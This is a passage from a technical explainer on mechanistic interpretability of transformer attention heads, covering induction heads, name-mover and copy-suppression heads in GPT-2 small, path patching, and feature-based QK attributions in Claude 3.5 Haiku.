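Reversing the sign makes the head avoid B, and swapping the dimensions makes it attend to whatever follows the other token. Only the original weights implement induction, and only they have two positive eigenvalues. The argument is stronger still for the OV matrix, because it was not used to select the heads. There was no reason to expect heads with high K-composition to be copying heads unless they were doing something like induction.

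The reply answers the charge of circularity, but positive eigenvalues don't prove matching or copying for every token. The researchers had also already seen the heads' attention patterns when they derived the two predictions, so they were checking an explanation rather than discovering one from the weights alone.

The composition scores suggested that V-composition hardly matters in this model, and a separate intervention experiment by Elhage and colleagues supported this. They recorded all attention patterns, then ran the model again with those patterns fixed and every head's output withheld from the residual stream, which left only the direct path from the current token to the prediction. They saved the withheld outputs and inserted them in the next run, which added the effect of each head acting alone. Repeating this step added the effect of pairs of heads joined by V-composition, which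 improved the predictions only slightly. Because the attention patterns stayed fixed, the experiment did not test K-composition.

Chris Olah, who co-wrote the 2021 paper, noted in a 2023 follow-up that Chan and colleagues had since characterised induction heads more rigorously with causal scrubbing. In this method, researchers turn an explanation into a claim about which activations are interchangeable, swap those activations between inputs, and check whether the model still behaves the same way. For example, under the simple algorithm, the key at B depends only on the preceding token, A. Replacing that key with the key from any other position that follows an A should therefore leave the head's attention unchanged.

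### From two layers to 13 billion parameters

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, asked whether the same heads explain in-context learning, a model's ability to use earlier text to better predict later text. They measured it as the difference in loss (prediction error) between the 50th and the 500th token. They studied 34 models, from one-layer models to one with 40 layers and 13 billion parameters.

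"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" defines induction heads by their behavior on repeated random tokens, and no longer by their weights, because analysing weights and eigenvalues is much more complicated in large models with MLPs. An induction head must attend to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current one and raise that token's logit. The evidence from larger models is therefore mostly about what induction heads contribute, and only indirectly about whether their key weights work as they do in the two-layer model.

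In every model with more than one layer, in-context learning improved abruptly early in training, from less than 0.15 to about 0.4 nats (a unit of loss). Induction heads formed during the same period. One-layer models, which can't compose heads, showed neither change. After two occurrences of "Mrs Dursley", the models with more layers also became worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter", as one would expect if they were copying what had followed "Mrs" before.

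This is a correlation. Olsson and colleagues note that models might learn to compose layers in general at this time, which would produce induction heads along with other mechanisms that also improve in-context learning. They also had only about 15 training snapshots for the large models, so the two changes may coincide less closely than they appear to.

Two experiments provide better evidence about cause. One gave models shifted keys directly. Each head received a learned number σ between 0 and 1, and its key at position j became

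σ k_j + (1 − σ) k_{j−1}

When σ is close to 0, the key comes almost entirely from the previous position, so the model no longer needs a previous-token head. With this change, one-layer models did develop in-context learning, and two-layer models developed it earlier. The experiment directly tests the weight analysis's premise that an induction head needs the previous token in its keys. Shifted keys were enough for a large improvement, but the experiment doesn't rule out that large models could achieve one in other ways.

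The other experiment removed heads one at a time from trained models. In small attention-only models, almost all in-context learning appeared to come from induction heads. In small models with MLPs, removing them also reduced it, but the size of their contribution was less certain, because MLPs and attention heads can work together and other heads can mask a loss. Olsson and colleagues did not have these ablations for their full-scale models. They graded their strongest evidence as follows:

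| Models | Induction heads contribute to in-context learning | They account for most of it |
|---|---|---|
| Small, attention only | Strong, causal | Strong, causal |
| Small, with MLPs | Strong, causal | Medium, causal |
| Large | Medium, correlational and mechanistic | Medium, correlational |

Olsson and colleagues reported that all induction heads in the small models from 2021 had the expected K-composition term and a copying OV matrix. They argued that one can in some cases identify induction heads from the parameters, much as a programmer recognises an algorithm in source code. But they could not reverse engineer induction heads in models with MLPs.

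Some heads in Olsson and colleagues' largest model also did things that matching identical tokens can't explain. One head repeated random sequences and also attended to the corresponding word when the model translated between English, French and German. Another matched categories in lines such as "June grape: 1" and "blue pear: 3", where the number depends on whether the first word is a month or a color and whether the second is an animal or a fruit. At the colon, it put about 65% of its attention on earlier lines of the same type. Olsson and colleagues suspect that such heads apply the same algorithm to more abstract features computed by earlier layers. If so, a table of tokens would show only part of what their key weights match.

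Their full-scale models with more than 16 layers also contained a few heads that have the attention pattern of induction heads but lower the logit of the token they attend to. So a head's QK matrix can implement the search while its OV matrix does the opposite of copying.

### Composition scores during training

If we follow the weights through training, we can see whether the match appears when the algorithm implies it should, which the trained model alone can't show. Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) did this in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers* for a two-layer attention-only model with about 3 million parameters. The model first learned which tokens tend to follow which, and then common longer sequences. Previous-token heads formed between about 6,500 and 17,000 training steps, and induction heads between 8,500 and 17,000.

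K-composition scores between the two previous-token heads and the two induction heads rose during the last two of these stages. The induction heads' scores with other first-layer heads later fell. Overall weight growth could not produce this contrast, because the scores are divided by the matrices' norms.

The heads that would form the circuit had begun to compose before step 6,500. Hoogland and colleagues conclude that the circuit's foundations were in place before any measurable change in the model's outputs or attention patterns. This may be slightly too strong, because they also report that some first-layer heads began attending more to the previous token in the same period. Still, the weights showed early signs of a mechanism that the model was not yet using much.

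A composition score measures only the overall strength of a match. Bietti and colleagues (2023) developed memory recall probes, which are more specific. They measure during training whether the weights have acquired the alignments that an induction mechanism should have. In the worked example, such a probe would test whether a key built from a copied A matches the query for A better than the query for B. Swapping dimensions 3 and 4 would make the weights fail this test but leave the composition score at 0.71.

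Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024) studied the same kind of model in *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* and found that K-composition also serves a different purpose, so something more specific is needed. Some heads memorise multigrams, which are common sequences whose tokens need not be adjacent. While the induction heads formed, K-composition rose between the multigram heads of the two layers and fell between the first-layer multigram heads and the induction heads.

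One second-layer multigram head helps to match brackets. When Wang and colleagues removed the first-layer multigram heads' contribution to that head alone, it became worse at closing nested brackets, but the effect on simple brackets was small by the end of training. So high K-composition suggests that heads are cooperating, but not necessarily to perform induction.

The two induction heads in this model also differed. Removing one did more damage to the model's predictions of repeated patterns with punctuation and special characters, and its weights mattered more on computer code. Knowing that both heads implement induction is therefore not enough to tell which texts each head matters on.

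### A second algorithm for the same behavior

The clearest limit on the inference is that induction doesn't require a previous-token head. If a model adds position vectors to the stream, it can use what Olsson and colleagues call pointer arithmetic, and they report evidence of this in GPT-2. It goes like this on "A B A":

1. At the last A, an earlier head attends to the first A and copies its position, 1, into the stream.
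2. The induction head's query weights read this position and rotate it one step forward, to position 2.
3. The head attends to position 2, where it finds B, and copies it.

The attention pattern is the same as before, but the earlier head now feeds the induction head's queries instead of its keys. Observing the behavior would not distinguish the two mechanisms. Examining the weights could, but only if researchers look for both kinds of composition, since a search for K-composition with a previous-token head would miss this one. The second algorithm is not available with rotary position encoding, which applies positions inside each head and leaves no position vector in the residual stream.

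### Heads that copy meanings

Induction heads can also differ in what they copy. Many words consist of several tokens, such as "w", "ax" and "wing" for "waxwing". In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) found heads that copy such a word as a unit. They identified these heads by patching, not by reading weights, in four open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters from the Llama, OLMo and Pythia families.

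Each prompt contained a series of random tokens followed by a word such as "waxwing", then the same series again and the word's first token, "w". A corrupted version had different tokens in its first half, so there was nothing to copy. The researchers took one head's output at the position just before the final "w" in the intact prompt and inserted it at the same position in the corrupted one. If this made "ax" more likely to follow the "w", the head was probably carrying the whole word and not just its first token. For comparison, they replaced the word with random tokens and measured which heads made the token right after the patched position more likely.

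The two searches found largely different heads, and a head's scores on them were uncorrelated. Token induction heads attend to the next token, as in the 2021 account. The heads that Feucht and colleagues call concept induction heads tend to attend to the last token of the next word. Suppose the text has contained "the windowpane", with the last word split into "window", "p" and "ane". When "the" comes up again, token heads attend to "window" and concept heads to "ane". A key that holds only the previous token can't produce the attention to "ane", because the token before it is "p" rather than "the". The key would need information from further back or about the word as a whole.

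Removing the heads confirmed that the two kinds have different functions. Without its token induction heads, Llama-2-7b could no longer copy nonsense, but it could still translate words and supply synonyms. Without its concept induction heads, it got worse at translation, synonyms and antonyms, while nonsense copying was unaffected. The model could still copy ordinary English words after either removal, since both kinds of head can copy them. Results for the other models were similar, though less clear for token heads in Pythia. When Feucht and colleagues removed 32 token heads from Llama-2-7b and asked it to copy a sentence exactly, it paraphrased the sentence.

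The information that concept heads carry doesn't seem to depend on the language. The researchers took the outputs of 80 such heads while Llama-2-7b was translating a word from Spanish to Italian, and inserted them while it was translating another word from Japanese to Chinese. The model then tended to give the Spanish word's meaning in Chinese. An OV table of single tokens is poorly suited to finding such heads, because they don't copy tokens.

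### Induction heads in newer models

Ablations continue to show that induction heads matter in models with MLPs. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports on models with 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters that had to learn artificial token sequences from the prompt. Without their induction heads, the two smaller models fell to chance, and the largest did much worse but stayed above chance. Removing the same number of other heads did little harm. This fills part of the gap Olsson and colleagues left, although these models are far smaller than current frontier systems. The ablations don't show whether the heads use shifted keys, since removing the heads would have the same effect whichever algorithm they implement.

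Researchers disagree more about how much of in-context learning induction heads explain. Function-vector heads are heads whose outputs convey which task a prompt's examples illustrate, such as giving antonyms. According to Feucht and colleagues, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) argue that these heads, rather than token induction heads, are mainly responsible for learning a task from a few examples. Function-vector heads may be related to concept induction heads, since in each of the two Llama models the same head was the strongest of both kinds. The two kinds still have separate roles in translation, where patching function-vector heads changed the output language but not the word's meaning.

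Part of the disagreement comes from two different measures of in-context learning. Olsson and colleagues measured how much better a model predicts later tokens, not how well it learns tasks from examples. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) applies both measures to a standard model, a grown one and a looped one. In all three, removing function-vector heads damaged learning from examples more than removing induction heads did. On ordinary text, removing function-vector heads hurt early predictions more, but that damage then largely levelled off, while the damage from removing induction heads kept growing with position and eventually exceeded it. The grown and looped models also depended more on induction heads than the standard model did, so the importance of these heads varies with how a model is built and trained.

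## Name-mover heads: found by intervention, then checked in the weights

Elhage and colleagues started from the weights, using composition scores to choose which heads to examine. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) instead began by altering activations inside GPT-2 small to find the heads that matter for one task, then used the weights to check what a few of those heads do. Their study is the main example of the view that researchers should find a mechanism through interventions and can use the weights to corroborate it.

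The task is indirect object identification. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary", the name that has occurred only once. Wang and colleagues generated such sentences from 15 templates, using single-token names. They measured the logit difference, here the logit of "Mary" minus that of "John". Across 100,000 sentences it averaged 3.56, and the correct name had the higher logit 99.3% of the time. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) gives an accuracy of 79.7% for the same model, so the result probably depends on the choice of prompts and on what counts as a success.

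### The circuit

Wang and colleagues describe a circuit of 26 attention heads in seven groups. Together the heads find the names in the sentence, rule out the one that occurs twice, and output the other.

| Heads | Where they act | What they mainly attend to | What they contribute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | "went" | The first "John" | A copy of "John" at the next position |
| Duplicate-token | The second "John" | The first "John" | The position of the earlier "John" |
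| Induction | The second "John" | "went" | The same position, found by another route |
| S-inhibition | The last token, "to" | The second "John" | A signal that steers name movers away from "John" |
| Name-mover | The last token | "Mary" | A higher logit for "Mary" |
| Negative name-mover | The last token | "Mary" | A lower logit for "Mary" |
| Backup name-mover | The last token | Varies by head | A higher logit for "Mary", mostly when the name movers are missing |

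The S in "S-inhibition" stands for the subject, John. The induction heads find their target in the usual way, but the circuit uses them to detect that "John" has occurred before, and where, rather than to predict that "went" comes next.

### Path patching

Ablating a head changes the input of every later component, so the result doesn't reveal which of them depended on it. Wang and colleagues therefore developed path patching, which tests one route at a time. Suppose we want to know whether head 8.6 (layer 8, head 6, both counted from zero) affects the name movers through their queries:

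1. Run the model on the original sentence and on a version with three unrelated names, such as "When Anna and Paul went to the store, Tom gave a drink to". Save the output of every head in both runs.
2. Run the original sentence again, but give head 8.6 its output from the altered sentence. Hold all other heads at their original outputs, and let the MLPs and normalisation recompute.
3. Save the queries that the name movers would compute in this run.
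4. Run the original sentence one last time with the saved queries in place, let everything after them proceed as normal, and measure the logit difference.

Because the other heads stay fixed in step 2, the change in head 8.6 can reach the queries only through the residual stream and the MLPs on the way. If the logit difference drops in step 4, this route matters for the task. The altered sentence has the same grammar but no repeated name, so the test removes the information about repetition and keeps most of the rest. A product of weights such as W_Q W_O would leave out whatever passes through the MLPs.

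Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the prediction. Patching the paths from heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 to the final logits greatly reduced the logit difference. These heads are the name movers, and on average they put 59% of their attention on "Mary". Patching the same paths from heads 10.7 and 11.10, the negative name movers, greatly increased the logit difference.

The researchers next looked for what the name movers depend on. Their input could come through queries, keys or values, but the researchers tested only the queries. They set the values aside because the name movers' OV matrices appeared to copy tokens. They set the keys aside because "Mary" comes early in the sentence, and a token can't draw on what follows it, so its key can hardly reflect that "John" will come up again. Both reasons are sensible, but neither is a test, and the one about values relies on reading the weights.

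Four heads had a large effect through the name movers' queries: 7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10. When Wang and colleagues patched all four routes at once, the name movers attended more to the first "John" and less to "Mary". This result is the evidence that the four heads influence where the name movers attend, and the reason for calling them S-inhibition heads.

Further path patching showed that the S-inhibition heads' values depend on the duplicate-token and induction heads, and that the induction heads' keys depend on previous-token heads 2.2 and 4.11. The researchers found no sign of induction by pointer arithmetic, since patching the induction heads' queries had no significant effect on this task.

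### Checking the name movers' value weights

If name movers copy names in general, their OV matrices should show it. Wang and colleagues took the residual stream at a name's position after the first MLP, called x here, and computed

W_U W_OV x

along with the final normalisation. This gives the logits the head would produce if it attended to that name alone. The copy score is the share of cases in which the name itself is among the five highest logits. Over 1,000 samples, all three name movers scored above 95%, against less than 20% for an average head. For the negative name movers the researchers reversed the sign of W_OV. Those heads then scored 98%, against 12% for an average head, so they push down the names they attend to as reliably as name movers raise them.

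The test uses slightly more than the weights, because x comes from the first layer's processing of real sentences. But it shows that the value weights read which name is present and that the output weights write it in a form the unembedding can decode. Consistent with this, the more a name mover attended to a name in the task sentences, the more strongly it wrote in that name's direction (correlation above 0.81).

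The copy score could not have replaced the interventions. It is calculated as if the head attended fully to the name, so it doesn't show when the head does so. MAPS showed that many other heads in GPT-2 small have similar tables, so the score also doesn't single out these three. Path patching showed which of the possible copiers the model relies on for this task.

A comparable token table for the name movers' QK matrices would have revealed little. In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) tested whether heads in GPT-2 small match a token on the query side with the same token on the key side, using several ways of representing the tokens. For the name movers, the matching token's median rank was never better than 561, so these heads don't match particular words in this sense. Their query weights respond to what the S-inhibition heads write.

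### What the S-inhibition heads write

Suppose an S-inhibition head adds the vector h to the stream at the last token. Ignoring normalisation and the usual division by 8, its contribution to a name mover's preference for "Mary" over the first "John" is

h^T W_QK (x_Mary − x_John)

where W_QK belongs to the name mover. This can be positive because h identifies the name "John" and the head avoids that name, or because h identifies the place where "John" first occurred and the head avoids that place, whatever name is there.

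Wang and colleagues separated the position information from the name information by replacing the S-inhibition heads' outputs with outputs from altered sentences. Swapping the order of the two names reverses the position information but leaves "John" as the repeated name. Using unrelated names in the same places keeps the position information and makes the name uninformative. The table gives the logit difference for each combination.

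| Name information | Original position | Reversed position |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.55 | −0.99 |
| Unrelated name | 2.45 | −1.96 |
| Reversed | 1.77 | −3.16 |

Let p be 1 for the original position and −1 for the reversed one, and let t be 1, 0 or −1 for the three rows. The results then fit

logit difference ≈ 2.31p + 0.99t

with an average error of 7% of the original value. Both kinds of information matter, but position matters more than twice as much. With the position reversed, the model prefers "John" even when the name information is correct.

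Reading this connection through the vocabulary would miss the larger of the two effects, because a token table contains no positions. The table for the path from an S-inhibition head to a name mover's queries is W_E^T W_OV^T W_QK W_E, where W_OV belongs to the S-inhibition head. Large negative diagonal entries would show that the name mover attends less to the name it receives.

Adding position vectors to the table may not be enough either, because nobody has fully worked out how the model represents the position it writes. When Wang and colleagues patched in outputs from sentences with a longer opening but the same distance between the two "John"s, the logit difference stayed at 3.57. The signal therefore seems to depend on relative position, and it passes through at least two earlier heads. Patching the duplicate-token and induction heads with altered positions had at least 88% of the effect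 of patching the S-inhibition heads, while altering only the repeated name had less than 8%. *Talking Heads* later looked for such signals in low-rank channels between heads.

The weights support the last step of the mechanism well, but much of the circuit has not yet been checked in the weights. The evidence for the earlier steps comes from interventions and attention patterns. Wang and colleagues wanted to test whether the duplicate-token heads' QK matrices match identical tokens and whether their OV matrices copy positions, and to repeat the 2021 parameter analysis on the induction heads, but did not have time.

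### How much of the behavior the circuit covers

To test the circuit as a whole, Wang and colleagues replaced all activations outside it, except those of the MLPs, with averages from sentences with three different names. The circuit's 26 heads preserved 87% of the logit difference.

A circuit can score well here and still leave out a lot, since the model could have a second circuit that does the same job. So the researchers also removed the same heads from the circuit and from the full model, and compared the resulting logit differences. The two stayed close when they removed random sets or whole groups of heads. But when they searched for the sets that would make the two differ most, they found some that produced a gap of up to 3.09, almost as large as the original logit difference. These sets mixed heads from several groups, and the researchers could not interpret them.

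The account did yield a correct prediction. If the model relies on repetition to rule out a name, repeating the right name should make it prefer the wrong name more often. With an extra sentence such as "Mary had a good day", the model preferred the wrong name 23% of the time. When the extra sentence mentioned John instead, it did so only 0.4% of the time. Wang and colleagues concede that someone could have thought of such sentences without knowing the circuit.

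### Head 10.7 and copy suppression

Negative name movers work against the right answer on this task, but McDougall and colleagues found that one of them, head 10.7, has a general function on ordinary web text. They call it copy suppression. For example, in "All's fair in love and", earlier layers tend to predict "love" again because it has just occurred. Head 10.7 attends back to "love" and lowers its logit, which makes "war" more likely. In a sample of the cases where the head helps the model most, 80% fitted this description.

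This is a clear example of a head whose query weights respond to something that earlier layers represent, namely their current prediction. When earlier layers predict a token, they write along its unembedding vector. The researchers therefore used unembedding vectors as the query input and the first MLP's output for each token as the key input:

- QK table: W_U W_QK MLP_0(W_E)
- OV table: W_U W_OV MLP_0(W_E)

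In the QK table, the strongest match for a predicted token was the same token in 95.72% of cases. In the OV table, 84.70% of tokens were among the ten whose logits fall most when the head attends to them. On real text, when the head put more than 10% of its attention on a token, that token was among the ten most suppressed 78.24% of the time.

GPT-2 uses the same matrix for embedding and unembedding, so the QK result might show only that the head matches similar vectors. To check this, McDougall and colleagues used the first MLP's output on the query side as well. The matches became much weaker, which supports the claim that the head responds specifically to predicted tokens. They also ran the QK test on every head in GPT-2 medium. The two heads that stood out most were among the three that most reduce the model's preference for the right answer on the indirect-object task, so the weight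 test agreed with the heads' behavior in this model too.

To see how much of head 10.7 the account explains, they removed everything from its output except copy suppression. They kept only its contributions from the 5% of earlier tokens that the model was predicting most strongly, and from those only the part that lowers the attended token's own logit. They then measured how far the model's predictions moved, using KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two sets of probabilities:

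effect explained = 1 − (shift with only copy suppression left) / (shift with the head's direct effect removed)

The result was 76.9%. The figure depends on the measure, however. By the average absolute change in loss, it would be 45%.

This experiment also kept the head's actual attention to the selected tokens, so it didn't test whether the query weights get that attention from the direction in the QK table. McDougall and colleagues tested this in a stricter experiment, where they recomputed the attention to each earlier token from only the part of the stream along that token's unembedding vector. This preserved 25% of the head's effect. Including the directions of related tokens, such as plurals, and fitting a scale and an offset for every token in the vocabulary raised this to 61%.

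A QK table that is right for nearly every token can still leave out much of what the head responds to. The missing part comes largely from the same earlier heads that supply the part the table captures. On the indirect-object task, heads 9.6 and 9.9 contribute most to head 10.7's preference for "Mary", and slightly more of that contribution is perpendicular to Mary's unembedding vector than parallel to it. McDougall and colleagues don't know what the perpendicular part represents. In most of the cases where their improved version failed badly, the head attended most to a capitalised word. They suspect that these cases are also copy suppression and that their chosen directions fail to capture it.

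### Backup name movers

When Wang and colleagues ablated all three name movers, the logit difference fell by only 5%. Path patching showed that other heads were writing "Mary" in their place, and the researchers labelled eight of these backup name movers. Four had already resembled name movers before the ablation, two attended equally to both names and copied both, and the other two mostly attended to "John". The negative name movers also pushed less against the right answer, and head 10.7 even began to push towards it. Wang and colleagues suspect that the cause is dropout, a training technique that randomly disables parts of the network and so could favour models with spare heads.

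The name movers have a large direct effect on the output, but ablation alone would make them seem unimportant because later heads make up for their loss. A small ablation effect is therefore poor evidence that the weights have been misread. Reading the weights alone can instead overstate a head's importance, because a backup head may have an OV matrix that copies names yet contribute little in the intact model.

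The weights do help to explain why the backup heads respond when the name movers are removed. McDougall and colleagues multiplied the name movers' OV matrices into the query side of later heads and looked at the entries for 141 names. When a name mover copies a name, negative heads attend to that name more and backup heads attend to it less. The backup heads copy what they attend to, so they copy "Mary" more once the name movers are removed. The negative heads suppress "Mary" less because the name movers are no longer copying it. The two negative heads account for 39% of the compensation on this task.

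Backup heads are also harder to explain in terms of the vocabulary than negative heads. McDougall and colleagues removed the part of the name movers' output that lies along Mary's unembedding vector, and most backup heads responded to the rest much as they had to the full output.

The word "backup" suggests that these heads wait for a failure. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, dispute this. Ablation compares only two states, so it can't distinguish a head that switches on from one that always responds in proportion to its input. They moved name movers 9.6 and 9.9 gradually from their normal outputs to their outputs for a sentence with the names exchanged. On their scale λ runs from 1 (normal) through 0 (no preference for either name) to −1 (exchanged). They then fitted each later head's contribution to the right answer with a straight line:

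contribution = a + γλ

A negative γ means that the head contributes more as the name movers' signal weakens. Of the ten heads from the circuit literature in the last two layers, seven showed a clear and roughly linear response, all with negative γ. It was −0.89 for head 10.7 and between −0.13 and 0 for the other six. On this account, the heads already counteract the name movers in the intact model, and ablation only removes the signal they were counteracting.

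The researchers also tested whether the weights predict the strength of the response. For each of the ten heads, they measured how well the query, key and value weights align with the direction in which the name movers write. Alignment with the query weights had a rank correlation of 0.82 with the size of γ. For the key and value weights, the correlations were about −0.25 and not significant. This agrees with McDougall and colleagues' analysis, in which the name movers also act through later queries.

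This result is encouraging evidence for reading weights, but it comes from ten heads in one model, and the alignment doesn't show whether a head supports or opposes the name movers. Comparing pairs of heads also can't show that one of the ten, negative head 11.10, responds to the name movers largely through head 10.7. Ahmad and colleagues add that their intermediate tests show the response is smooth, but not necessarily linear. Leaving the normal run out of the fit also somewhat changes which heads pass their criteria.

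### The same task in other models

GPT-2 small's circuit is far more elaborate than the task requires. *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers* describes models trained only on a symbolic version, with six names and 60 possible sequences. A one-layer model with a single head copied both names equally and could not choose between them. With two heads, one layer was enough for perfect accuracy. At the last position, one head roughly adds the two names and the other roughly subtracts the wrong one from the right one:

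(Mary + John) + (Mary − John) = 2 × Mary

The real heads are less tidy, because the subtracting head also adds some of the right name. Position information also matters, since the same design reached only about 70% without it.

A one-layer solution involves no composition between heads, so a search for composition would find nothing. A two-layer version with one head per layer did use composition. Withholding the first head's output from the second head's queries reduced accuracy by about 100%, compared with 93% when it was withheld from the values and 27% when it was withheld from the keys. Queries are similarly important in GPT-2 small, although these models have no MLPs and only had to learn one fixed pattern.

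Models of the same size and design can differ as well. In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared GPT-2 small with five models of the same architecture that differ from one another only in their training seed. They took pairs of sentences with different answers and moved the outputs of selected heads at the last token from one sentence to the other. They looked for the smallest set of heads that transferred the answer more than 90% of the time. GPT-2 small needed three heads, and no pair among its 144 was enough. In each of the other five models, exactly one pair was enough. All six models were at least 98.9% accurate, so the difference could not be seen from their accuracy.

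He and colleagues also found that such experiments need many prompts. With 100 prompts per set, the usual practice of taking the success rate directly from the sample accepted claims that were false by half a percentage point 38% of the time. With 2,000 prompts, it still accepted them 16% of the time.

Larger models show the kind of redundancy that Wang and colleagues found. *Transformers converge to invariant algorithmic cores* (2026) covers six models, including versions of Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and Qwen2.5. In each, the researchers identified a small set of directions that carries the answer at the second occurrence of the repeated name, and another at the last token. They removed these directions and scored how well the model could still tell the right name from the wrong one, with 0.5 as chance. In five of the models, the score was 0.76 to 0.88 after they removed the directions at the repeated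 name, and 0.72 to 0.97 after they removed those at the last token. It fell to 0.55 or less when they removed both. In GPT-2 small, removing the directions at the repeated name alone lowered the score to 0.52.

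## The case for reading weights together with real inputs

Tables of words left out much of what head 10.7 responds to, and they omit positions, which affect the name movers. Some researchers therefore apply the weights to features from real inputs instead of the vocabulary. They run the model on a text, split the residual stream at each position into features, and use W_QK to calculate how much each pair of features added to a head's attention score.

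### Expanding a score into pairs of features

Suppose we have a dictionary of feature directions f_1, f_2, … for the stream that a head reads, for example from a sparse autoencoder. We can then write the stream at the attending position i and at the attended position j as

x_i = Σ_a α_a f_a + b + ε_i

x_j = Σ_c β_c f_c + b + ε_j

The numbers α_a and β_c are activations, which measure how strongly each feature is present on this text. Most of them are zero. The vector b is a constant bias that the autoencoder adds every time, and ε is the error, meaning whatever the features miss. Multiplying out gives

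x_i^T W_QK x_j = Σ_a Σ_c α_a β_c (f_a^T W_QK f_c) + terms containing b or ε

Each pair contributes the product of its query-side activation, its key-side activation, and a number that depends only on the weights. A strong match in the weights makes only the last factor large.

Suppose a head responds to the query features "a person comes next" and "a place comes next", and to the key features "first name" and "city". In the text "Mary flew to Paris and thanked", the person feature has an activation of 3 at "thanked" and the place feature has 0. "Mary" has 2 for first name and 0 for city. "Paris", which is also a first name, has 1 for first name and 2 for city.

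| Query feature, key feature | Weight entry | Contribution at "Mary" | Contribution at "Paris" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person next, first name | 2 | 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 | 3 × 1 × 2 = 6 |
| Person next, city | 0.5 | 3 × 0 × 0.5 = 0 | 3 × 2 × 0.5 = 3 |
| Place next, first name | −1 | 0 × 2 × −1 = 0 | 0 × 1 × −1 = 0 |
| Place next, city | 6 | 0 × 0 × 6 = 0 | 0 × 2 × 6 = 0 |
| Total | | 12 | 9 |

Someone with only the weights would see the 6 and conclude that the head looks for cities. On this text that entry contributes nothing, even at "Paris", because the model isn't expecting a place. But the head would favor cities if the text ended "and returned to" and the two query activations there were 0 and 3. "Mary" would then score −6 and "Paris" 33. We can tell from the weight entry what the head would do if both features were active, but we need the activations to know whether they are.

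Among the leftover terms, a query-side feature multiplied by the key-side bias is the same at every key position, so softmax cancels it. The query-side bias multiplied by a key-side feature differs between key positions, and shifts the head's attention toward that feature whatever the current token is. A large error term means the head used something the dictionary doesn't contain.

### QK attributions in Claude 3.5 Haiku

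Kamath and colleagues computed these terms, which they call QK attributions, for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. They wanted to fill a gap in attribution graphs, which trace a prediction back through the features that led to it but take the attention patterns as given. For the prompt "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", such a graph shows that the model predicted "Sally" because some heads attended to "Sally", but not why they attended there.

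The procedure has four steps:

1. Train a sparse autoencoder on the residual stream at every layer.
2. Find the heads that carried the information. For a source feature v_s and a target feature v_t one layer later, with activations a_s and a_t, a head's contribution to the link is a_s a_t (v_t^T W_OV v_s) times its share of attention.
3. Expand those heads' attention scores and list the pairs by size, each with a description of its two features.
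4. Change the activation of a listed feature, but only where these heads' queries or keys read it, and check whether the attention and the prediction change.

The autoencoders at every layer keep step 2 manageable because each link then passes through one head at a time. The number of possible chains of heads between two features grows exponentially with the number of layers separating them. The drawback is that attributions through MLPs are no longer linear, so they may hold only for the prompt studied.

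On the "Aunt Sally" prompt, the heads that bring "Sally" forward combine two heuristics, attending to any name and attending to the name of an aunt or uncle. Earlier heads put the aunt-or-uncle information on the "Sally" token by matching "first name" features in the query with "title preceding a name" features in the key. Both steps involve categories, unlike the steps in Elhage and colleagues' two-layer model. Kamath and colleagues left out the effect of position, though they expect it to matter when a text contains several names with titles.

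An intervention supports this account. When the researchers removed the aunt-or-uncle features from the keys at "Sally", the model stopped repeating the name and predicted generic aunt names. To get this effect, they had to remove the features in roughly 3–10% of all heads. Fewer than half as many heads were enough when they froze the attention of the other heads, so they suspect that later heads otherwise compensate for the loss, as in GPT-2 small.

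An attention score often has several independent sources. In a version of the text that contains "Aunt Mary Sue" and breaks off after the second "Aunt Mary", "Mary" features in the query match "token after 'Mary'" features in the key, and aunt-or-uncle features match each other. Pairing a feature from one match with a feature from the other contributes little to the score, so the head makes at least two separate comparisons. The query-side bias also interacts with general name features, which suggests that these heads tend to attend to names in any text.

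The attributions also overturned a guess. When asked whether the color of a banana is yellow, Haiku answers "Yes", and with "red" it answers "No". Kamath and colleagues had expected the model to work out the banana's color first and then compare it with the stated one, but they found no clear evidence of that. Instead, two sets of heads compare the stated color with "banana" directly:

| Pair of features | Effect on concordance heads' score | Effect on discordance heads' score |
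|---|---|---|
| Yellow and banana | Raises it | Lowers it |
| Red and banana | Lowers it | Raises it |

Raising one "red" feature and lowering one "yellow" feature in these heads' queries was enough to change the answer from "Yes" to "No". The same heads distinguish "18+5=23" from "18+6=23". A direct reading of the weights can agree with the attributions, as it does here. The eigenvalues of W_QK, which can be computed without features or text, tend to be positive for the concordance heads and negative for the discordance heads. But no one could have learned from the eigenvalues alone that the heads compare fruits with colors.

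For opposites, interventions supported the attributions less evenly. When prompted in French, Haiku completes "the opposite of 'small' is" with "grand" (big). Weakening the "opposite" features in the relevant heads' queries made it predict synonyms of "small" instead, and weakening the "adjective" features in the keys had a similar but smaller effect.

QK attributions explain attention scores rather than attention patterns. A head may attend to one token mainly because something lowers the scores of the others, and Kamath and colleagues can find such effects only by inspecting the other positions by hand. Error terms can also leave an explanation incomplete. On a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended, they found that "correct answer" features guided attention, but these terms hid most of how the model computed those features.

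### Features chosen in advance

A known task allows us to define the features ourselves instead of hoping that an autoencoder finds them. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, did this for the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small. They described each sentence by three attributes: the right answer (Mary), the repeated name (John) and which of the two comes first. The feature for a given value v of an attribute is

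u_v = (average activation over sentences with v) − (average activation over all sentences)

They used 20,000 sentences to calculate such features for the queries and keys of every head in Wang and colleagues' circuit. Each query or key is then approximately the overall average plus three features, so the score becomes a short sum of dot products between the query's terms and the key's terms. These dot products already account for W_Q and W_K, because the features describe queries and keys rather than the residual stream.

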